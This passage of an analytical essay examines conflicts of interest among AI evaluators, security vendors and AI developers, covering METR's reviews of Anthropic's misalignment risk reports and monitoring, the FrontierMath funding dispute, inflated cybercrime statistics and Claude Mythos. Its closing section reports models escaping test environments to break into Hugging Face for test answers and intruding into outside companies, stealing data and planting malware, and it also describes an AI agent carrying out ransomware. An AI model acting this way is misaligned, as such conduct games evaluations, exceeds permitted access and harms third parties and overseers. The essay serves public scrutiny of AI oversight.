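Taxpayers fund the government institutes, and METR also receives money from the British institute and from a small contract with the European AI Office. Public money makes fees unnecessary but doesn't guarantee access to models. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that developers choose whether to let outsiders test their private models. A government that wants its own AI industry to succeed also has a stake in the test results.

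Irregular, a security company whose test results appear in developers' system cards, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million in venture capital. Venture investors make money only if a company grows quickly, so Irregular needs demand for AI security work to keep rising.

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that funding for the evaluations should come from a pooled fund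 or a government, but that neither source exists yet.

A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that its evaluators, who also include SecureBio and METR, should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees, since it takes in roughly $70 billion a year. Its work helping companies and governments deploy AI is a bigger worry, because an alarming finding about Claude could frighten clients who want to use it and lose Accenture their consulting fees. Auditors in Enron's day faced a different conflict, since the consulting fees they risked losing came from the company they audited.

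The pooled fund that Anthropic says it would prefer resembles the central pool in the Gujarat experiment. That experiment also relied on random assignment and re-checks, but Anthropic itself chose Accenture, and nobody has announced a plan for a second team to repeat Accenture's tests.

### Pressure toward mild findings and toward alarm

An evaluator paid by a developer has the same reason to be lenient as the bond raters that began charging issuers in the 1970s. Even without fees, an evaluator can lose access to a developer's models. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and so few companies build frontier models that a quarrel with even one of them would leave METR with significantly fewer models to test.

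Developers also decide how much an evaluator sees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the safeguards around them are adequate. An evaluator who wants more access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessment as useful for confirming evaluations and building confidence in safety claims "in appropriate contexts." This description fits a service to developers more than a check on them, although outside experts can provide both.

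Some critics think evaluators are too mild, whoever pays them. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators let companies carry on until somebody proves that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to prove that it is safe. The essay cites the UK institute's own statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. An evaluator's report that it found no dangerous ability can therefore help a developer more than the evidence warrants.

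Other incentives favor alarm. Evaluators exist because people worry about AI. They would have trouble raising money if the worry faded, and a series of reports that nothing was wrong would make fundraising harder. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, including a new program to assess whether the AI industry poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) then described to donors what METR had found with their money.

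The convictions of testers and funders may matter more than money. METR's stated mission is to help the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes," and it believes that humanity could lose control of AI systems. People who share that belief are more likely to take a job there. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, told applicants for AI evaluation funding that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play. Applicants who disagreed might have chosen not to say so. However, a funder has to explain what it wants to pay for, and the statement was a criticism of evaluations, not a claim that any model was dangerous.

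METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that the group was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives," and gave the employees' gifts and the free access as examples. METR has since banned those gifts. METR also says that independent funding lets it choose its own research and helps keep its results accurate. This addresses the concern about fees better than the concerns about access or conviction.

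These pressures would matter less if evaluators had a standard test that gave everyone the same answer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behavior, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants developers to publish the evidence about risk, so that people don't have to rely on anyone's private judgment, including an evaluator's.

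### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare models. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

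Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50, which Epoch kept back to check OpenAI's results. Epoch said it had approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, because a benchmark of that quality is expensive to build.

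Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in January 2025 that the contract had barred the group from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the questions. Many of them had not known about OpenAI's access. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the material.

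The holdout set was a useful but small safeguard. If a model solves 25% of such problems, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its scores on the 250 questions that OpenAI could see and the 50 that it could not. The holdout could therefore reveal that a model had memorized the answers, but not that it had gained a few points from them. Hidden questions may also have side effects. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of developers, evaluators and customers, and found that private questions brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to test because the market was not real.

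When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. In December, OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power, and the two sets of questions were not identical, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. No one has shown that Epoch wrote easier questions to please its client, either. The harm was that outsiders read the December score without knowing that OpenAI owned the test.

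FrontierMath measures an ability that developers like to advertise, so OpenAI wanted a high score. On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer would usually want a low score, and could use the same kind of access to train a model to refuse or fail those questions. For both kinds of test, the terms of the contract matter as much as the evaluator's honesty. Epoch gave up ownership and, for a time, the right to say who was paying. Earlier disclosure would probably have helped more here than in the experiments by Cain and colleagues, because the mathematicians could have declined to take part.

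Epoch AI now lists its paid work in *Support us*, which shows that OpenAI hired it again in 2026 to audit FrontierMath's data and build a checker for a set of open mathematical problems. Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office and METR are also clients. Epoch may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Having several clients makes it less dependent on any one of them, but two of the largest developers still pay an organization that measures their progress.

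### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. It claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if those judgments were wrong. The report also included Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review was not independent.

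METR published its review of that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

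In terms of p × L × r, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that p, the chance of disaster, was low, but doubted r, the effect of the safeguards. Anthropic reached the same conclusion but relied more on r, a difference that someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed. The difference matters because the reason METR found convincing will weaken as models become more capable.

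The review had limited independence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of it, and the reviewers, who worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, called the review "relatively lightweight." But Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it made only minor changes after the company's comments and did not alter its conclusions. The harsh wording is good evidence that Anthropic didn't use its veto to silence criticism in this case. It can't show how evaluators behave in general, because the public might never learn of a review that a developer had blocked.

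METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a section on automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. Anthropic still let METR review the August report, and then gave it more access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported in October that six METR evaluators were moving into the company, which could not veto their findings. So at least one developer kept inviting a critic back while under public pressure to accept outside scrutiny.

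METR's record doesn't fit a simple incentive to raise alarm either. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which is not the finding most likely to bring in donations. Earlier in the year, METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

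The first results under the new terms appeared on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A developer would otherwise make this judgment alone, and METR's was less favorable than Anthropic's.

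More access also meant more evidence that evaluators could not publish. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and METR was free to disclose that it had left evidence out and to describe in general terms what was missing. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might read it differently, but for now only people to whom Anthropic grants access can examine it.

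## Firms that sell protection against AI threats, 2023 to 2026

An evaluator usually reports on one company's models. A safety vendor, which sells protection against AI-related harms, more often makes claims about the whole world, such as how many cyberattacks use AI or how many deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voice recordings made with AI) are circulating. Companies and governments use these figures to decide what to spend on protection, and vendors use them as advertising. A vendor gains from high estimates of all three terms in the formula p × L × r. It can produce a high estimate without lying, because the usual way of measuring cybercrime losses tends to exaggerate them.

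### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Most estimates of cybercrime losses come from surveys, and *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why those surveys go wrong. Suppose a firm questions 1,000 people and scales the answers up to a population of 200 million. Each respondent then represents 200,000 people, so one person who reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate. If that person actually lost $5,000 and typed an extra zero, the estimate is $9 billion too high.

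Such errors don't cancel out, because respondents can understate a loss only down to zero but can exaggerate it by any amount. The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 2% of people have been victims, a survey of 1,000 people will include about 20 victims, and if their losses are as unequal as American wealth, roughly half of the estimated losses will come from one person. Victims may also be more eager to answer. If they are five times as likely to respond as other people, the crime will look about five times as common as it is.

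The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, ran into this problem in a 2006 survey of identity theft. It discarded two of nearly 5,000 answers. Those two would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion. The commission had nothing to sell, so these errors aren't limited to vendors' surveys. But a firm that would profit from a large total has less reason to check an implausibly high answer.

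Florêncio and Herley would disregard any survey that hides its method or reports an average loss without the median, the middle value when victims' losses are ranked by size. An average far above the median means a few respondents supplied most of the total. Both researchers worked at Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in how dangerous computing seems, but readers can check their arithmetic without having to trust the company.

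Other surveys measure how worried people are. The security firm CrowdStrike sponsored a survey of 1,100 security leaders in which 38% of the chief security officers ranked "AI-enabled ransomware" as their top concern. In *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, Gooding (2025) points out that the survey offered no evidence of such attacks. Security leaders hear a lot about AI from the firms that sell to them, so a vendor that surveys their fears may partly be measuring the effect of its industry's advertising. Emergent's survey of opinion leaders on biological attacks had a similar weakness.

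### The 80% ransomware figure

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to release them. In April 2025, a cybersecurity program at MIT's Sloan School of Management issued a working paper written with Safe Security, a firm that sells an AI-based system for measuring cyber risk. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) to criminals who use AI.

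Siegel and colleagues reached the second number by labeling eight gangs as AI users and adding up all their attacks, whether or not AI had played a part in each. LockBit, the largest gang, accounted for 815. A gang that had once asked a chatbot to polish an email could therefore have all its attacks that year counted as AI-driven. The paper did not define an AI-enabled gang, and some of its evidence for the labels was very weak. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, it cited a web page warning that the gang was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025.

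The total of 2,811 is even more doubtful. A later table in the paper lists ten "AI associated" gangs with their attacks for each year. The 2024 figures add up to exactly 2,811, the paper's figure for all recorded attacks. The eight labeled gangs account for 2,272 of these, and the other two, Play and Medusa, for the remaining 539. Siegel and colleagues seem to have divided the attacks of eight selected gangs by the attacks of ten selected gangs and left out all other gangs. If so, the 80% doesn't measure how common AI is in ransomware, even if every label was correct.

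Security researchers criticized the paper in October 2025, mostly over its labels. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said the claim that nearly all of them used AI was unsupported and untrue. The paper cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, but according to Gooding none of them mentioned AI. The paper also described the malware Emotet as AI-powered, although Emotet had been inactive for years.

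Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, one of them as a co-founder, as disclosed on the cover page. The paper recommended automated, AI-driven measurement of risk, which Safe Security sells, and cited the firm's own blog in support. Companies also pay to take part in the MIT program. Gooding did not consider that arrangement unethical in itself, but thought that unclear information about funding and review had let readers mistake the paper for independently checked research. At least one journalist accepted the figure. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote on a security news site that it rested on "comprehensive, real-world data."

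MIT took the paper down at the end of October and posted a note that it was being updated. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Michael Siegel, the paper's lead author, replied that its main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare now. Those points are reasonable but much more modest than the paper's subtitle, and in the second Siegel concedes that no good measurement yet existed. MIT does not appear to have published a revised version.

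The paper was right about at least one gang. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary from a British defense think tank, reports that BlackBasta's leaked internal chats show members discussing ChatGPT for writing phishing emails, fixing software and checking stolen addresses. But these were routine tasks, and they don't show that AI was driving the gang's attacks. The distinction matters because a company worried about AI-driven ransomware might buy a specialized product when it would gain more from ordinary precautions. Gooding cites incident data from several sources in which stolen passwords, weak login checks and unpatched software were the main ways attackers got in.

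Gooding's article appeared on the blog of Socket, another security vendor. Rival vendors can therefore correct one another, at least when a claim is public and the competitor has nothing to gain from repeating it.

### Eight million deepfakes

In an online case study about an official program to test deepfake detection tools, the UK government states that "around eight million deepfakes were shared" in 2025, compared with half a million two years earlier. National Technology News' *Government to collaborate with Microsoft on deepfake detection framework* then repeated the numbers as "government figures."

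The half million matches a forecast by DeepMedia, a company developing detection tools. *Deepfaking it* (2023), a news story about AI in the coming US election, reported DeepMedia's estimate that people would share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media that year. The eight million also began as a forecast, or at least circulated as one. In early 2025, Identity Week's *ACE leads the deepfake detection challenge* called it a projection for that year, before anyone could have counted the deepfakes. Doubling 500,000 every six months for two years gives exactly eight million, which suggests that someone extended a growth rate.

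By December 2025, a computer scientist writing in Fortune (2025) had credited the figures to a different source, the cybersecurity firm DeepStrike, and added that annual growth was nearing 900%. That rate is inconsistent with the figures. An increase from 500,000 to eight million in two years means the total quadrupled each year, or grew by 300%. At 900% a year, it would have reached 50 million. The article also applied the figures to deepfakes online, rather than to video and voice clips shared on social media in one year.

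None of this shows that eight million is too high. AI tools have made fake images and videos so easy to produce that a broad count might find many more, though a narrow one would find far fewer. Surfshark, which sells online privacy software, counted 580 deepfake incidents reported to have caused harm or controversy in the first half of 2025, up from 150 in all of 2024. A single incident can involve thousands of victims. The eight million figure and Surfshark's differ by a factor of thousands, and a vendor can cite whichever suits its argument.

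Official fraud statistics come closer to measuring what most buyers of protection care about. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that involved AI, with reported losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). That is about $40,000 per complaint, but only 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses from all cybercrime reported to the center. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts confirmed AI-assisted losses from these scams at $632 million, out of $8.6 billion in losses from all investment scams.

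The FBI warns that its AI figures may be too low. Many victims never file a complaint, and someone deceived by a cloned voice may not realize it was fake. Complaints, like survey answers, are also unverified. But the FBI adds up reported losses without scaling them to the whole population, so a victim who exaggerates by $50,000 adds $50,000 to the total, whereas the same exaggeration in a scaled-up survey could add $10 billion. The FBI's total is a rough minimum. It doesn't measure how many deepfakes exist or cover most of the harm from sexual or political ones, but it gives a buyer a better idea of the money at risk than a count of clips does.

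### What vendors see first

Vendors sometimes have the best evidence available because they watch their customers' networks. Police usually learn of an attack from a victim who knows only that the files are locked, but a vendor may have a record of each command the intruder entered, and how quickly, which can show whether the intruder was a person or a program.

In October 2025 Beaumont wrote that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described one in which an AI agent broke into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then moved on to the victim's database and attacked it for extortion. Sysdig named the operation JADEPUFFER and called it "the first documented case of agentic ransomware," according to Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER*. The agent retried steps that failed, which suggests that it could adapt without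 waiting for instructions.

Sysdig overstated one point when it said that the AI had run the attack "end-to-end." An analyst at the rival firm Expel noted that an unskilled person was still directing the agent (Scholes, 2026, *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*). The attacker had kept no keys for unlocking the data and had given no bitcoin address for the ransom. RUSI likewise found that a human had chosen the targets and overseen each stage. Still, the central finding holds up. A vendor discovered a real attack in which an AI agent carried out most of the technical work.

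The security firm ESET had earlier announced what it thought was the first AI-powered ransomware in criminal use, which it named PromptLock. It turned out to be a prototype by university researchers, as Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* recounts. ESET was right that the program used an AI model to write malicious code as it ran, but wrong about who had made it and why.

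Vendors' records are much better evidence that a kind of attack has happened than of how often it happens. One well-documented attack is enough to prove that AI agents can carry out ransomware operations. Estimating the percentage of attacks that use AI also requires a fair sample of attacks that don't, and attacks on a security firm's customers are not a fair sample. Those customers may be richer, better protected or more worried than other companies. A vendor could make its figures far more useful by stating how many customers it observed, what it counted as AI use and how many attacks showed no sign of it.

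These discoveries do not by themselves show how much the threat has increased. RUSI argues that security marketers misunderstand what limits criminals. Ransomware gangs already have more potential victims than they can handle. When the Cl0p gang used one software flaw to steal data on more than a thousand victims, it seems to have struggled to manage them all. AI that finds more ways in would therefore add little to such a gang's income. RUSI expects AI to matter more after the theft, when criminals have to search large numbers of stolen files for something a victim would pay to keep secret. Its evidence includes a report from another vendor, GuidePoint Security, that the gang FulcrumSec had used an AI model to do this during a negotiation.

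RUSI's argument depends on human labor continuing to limit how many victims a gang can handle. If agents like the one in JADEPUFFER also learn to choose targets and negotiate, a gang could handle many more victims at once, and easier ways to break in would be worth more to it. RUSI doesn't dismiss this possibility, but says there is little evidence of it so far.

### Biodefense startups backed by OpenAI

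Companies that sell protection against AI-assisted biological attacks have no such stream of incidents to learn from, so, like the sellers of anthrax vaccine, they depend on estimates of a rare event. OpenAI has invested in at least two of these companies. In October 2025 Valthos, which makes software for detecting biological threats and speeding up the design of countermeasures, announced $30 million from OpenAI and other investors. The next month OpenAI led a group of investors that put $15 million into Red Queen Bio, which aims to develop defenses against biological threats that AI might make possible.

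In June 2025, OpenAI said that its coming models might soon give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In July it released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards it had designed for models with that ability, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give such help. In an earlier exercise, which the research organization RAND published in January 2024, teams planning a hypothetical biological attack did not produce significantly better plans with a chatbot than with the internet alone. But those chatbots were much weaker than the models OpenAI was describing.

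A developer that owns part of a biodefense company can profit from fear of its own technology, but the sums make this an unlikely motive for OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had supplied all $15 million for Red Queen Bio and its stake had grown a hundredfold, the gain of about $1.5 billion would have been 0.3% of the $500 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in October 2025. Strict regulation prompted by the same fear could cost it far more. The investments are more likely to affect how OpenAI argues for releasing more capable models, because it can point to the defenses it has paid for when it argues that a release is safe enough, even if those defenses are years from working.

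The startups have a stronger incentive to give a high estimate, since they have little to sell if AI doesn't make biological attacks easier. Red Queen Bio has also helped measure what OpenAI's models can do. In December 2025 the two companies reported that GPT-5 had made a standard laboratory method for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. Both gained from an impressive result, OpenAI because it showed that the model was useful to scientists and Red Queen Bio because it suggested that AI was changing biology quickly. OpenAI also owned shares in Red Queen Bio, which raises the same concern about independence as when an evaluator owns shares in a developer. However, another laboratory could check the result by repeating the experiment.

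OpenAI makes a good argument in its defense that safeguards on its own models can't be enough, because other developers will release models with similar abilities, so society also needs better ways to detect and treat disease. Private investors are also paying for the kind of early work that taxpayers funded at VaxGen. If the threat turns out to be small, the investors will lose their own money, unless a government has already agreed to buy the products.

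## AI developers that describe the danger and sell the product, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's stakes in biodefense startups are small compared with its main business, which is selling the kind of AI it warns about. Anthropic and Google also warn about the kind of AI they sell. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Some critics have since said the companies inflate the danger of AI to win customers and favorable rules, while others say they understate the danger of whatever they are about to release.

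### The charge of fear-mongering

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. On this view, frightened legislators pass laws that large developers can afford to comply with but small ones can't.

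Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing," according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied more fully later that month. California's SB 53, the main state law Anthropic had supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

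The exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 was meant to crush startups. The point about customers is weaker, because it applies to startups that build apps on Anthropic's model Claude but not to those that train their own models. The latter are competitors, and Anthropic would lose little if regulation slowed them down. Large developers can also bear a fixed cost more easily than firms just above the threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a firm with $500 million in annual sales, but 0.07% for Anthropic, whose sales were then running at $7 billion a year. Carpenter and Moss would still want evidence that the law harmed the public and that Anthropic intended the harm. Sacks was not neutral either, since venture capitalists invest in the startups he said were suffering.

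Companies that favor open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a related dispute with Anthropic. In July 2026, Amodei denied wanting to ban such models, according to the business news site Capital Brief. He was responding to an open letter defending them, which Amazon Web Services had also signed even though it sells access to Claude. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that giving everyone powerful tools necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed."

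Such a rule would probably be harder on Anthropic's open-weight rivals, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. That is also the best safety argument for testing the model before release. A commercial motive and a sound reason can lead to the same proposal, so the motive alone doesn't show whether Anthropic is exaggerating. Comparing a specific warning with what outsiders found is more informative.

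### Claude Mythos and its chosen users

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Selected defenders would get access through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wrote that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws, that this ability would soon spread, and that the consequences "could be severe." It suggested that cybercrime might already cost the world around $500 billion a year, though it acknowledged the figure was hard to estimate.

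Anthropic chose who would get the model. The 11 other launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced.

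Anthropic described a threat, owned one of the best tools against it, and supplied that tool to companies that could become paying customers. It also used the announcement to argue that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology," a policy that would suit any American developer. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier called the program "a fantastic PR move." He said it was untrue that Mythos found flaws better than other models, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

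### What the testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had nothing to sell when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. In the second, models tried to take over an imitation company network, which required 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

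The imitation network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one, because no one was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview had also failed on a second network. A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which finished the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

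Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the difference between finding a flaw in software and working out how to use it in an attack. For the second skill, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics who had seen no difference between the two models were relying on results from an early version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks too easy to separate them. Epoch has done paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

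Schneier's doubts are better supported when it comes to finding flaws. At 21 organizations that Epoch tracked, reports of serious flaws rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the companies were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, heavily checked software that several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at assessing which flaws were dangerous.

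The headline numbers also shrank when people checked them. In an early progress report, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 flaws in open-source projects and that the model had rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms that Anthropic had engaged, examined 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as serious. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 flaws are serious, and the model overstated the number by about 60%. Anthropic published these results itself, which is some evidence that it was not trying to inflate the numbers.

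Few of the flaws have been fixed. About five months after the launch, VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about software flaws, counted 26,153 findings claimed by Anthropic, of which 2,736 appeared in the company's public ledger and 202 had been fixed. Many of the others were minor or unreviewed, so the fix rate of under 1% makes the program look worse than it was. Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many more flaws than they have had the capacity to report. Still, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed, just as BioPort's vaccine didn't protect anyone while the company couldn't release it. The British tests support a higher p in the formula p × L × r, but they don't show that Project Glasswing would avert much of the harm.

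### What the warning earned and cost

Two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a closely related model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Fable 5 had safeguards to block or limit dangerous uses, while approved organizations could use the less restricted Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) reported that Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, well under half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic was thus warning about the technology while vouching for its own public version, and those positions are consistent only if the safeguards work.

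In June, the government placed both new models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until Anthropic strengthened their security, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's warnings had probably made officials more willing to act. A vaccine maker doesn't run this risk when it warns of anthrax, because no official would respond by banning the vaccine.

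Vetted organizations now pay $8 and $40 per million tokens for the latest version of Mythos, about a third of the original rates, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These prices don't suggest that Anthropic kept the model scarce to charge more. But the company also sells Claude Security, which runs on the latest version, so its income from defense will grow if the threat does. It decides which security teams qualify for its most capable tools.

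### Promises to pause

The opposite charge is that developers, who mostly judge their own models, make them sound safer than they are. In September 2023, Anthropic tried to counter this temptation in its first safety policy by promising to pause development if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This may well be right, since one company's pause does not stop its rivals. But it is also the conclusion that requires the least sacrifice from Anthropic, and any developer could use the same argument to justify almost any release. In November more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which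 organized the statement, cited the February decision among its reasons.

The effect on Anthropic's risk estimates is harder to predict. A firm promise to pause gives staff a stronger reason not to find an alarming result, because a pause would be very expensive. Without the promise they can be franker, and Anthropic did raise its estimate of misalignment risk six months later. But a frank estimate is less useful to the public if the company no longer has to act on it.

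### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found intrusions that nobody had noticed. Months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet, Anthropic's models had entered three outside companies' systems, stealing data in one case and planting malicious software in another.

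The next case involved Meta. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems after Irregular, a security firm that also tests models for other developers, set up an evaluation incorrectly (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Irregular said the mistake was the same type as the one Anthropic had described. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case that month and judged that its models had behaved recklessly. The models had been told they were in a simulation and had discounted signs that they were not.

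Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public learned of the early cases only because the companies chose to report them, and that no independent body could have discovered them or forced their disclosure. Both support a bill that would create licensed outside verifiers. Hugging Face's security team had noticed the OpenAI break-in, so the public might have learned of it anyway. The argument fits Anthropic's cases better, because the company didn't know about them until it looked for them.

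The incidents count against the crudest forms of both charges. Developers did not invent their models' ability to break into computers, since the models had broken into those of companies that were not part of any exercise. The developers also did not hide these failures once they had found them. But a developer can understate a risk without hiding anything. For months Anthropic assessed its models' risk without knowing that they had attacked outsiders, and METR's October review later found the company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

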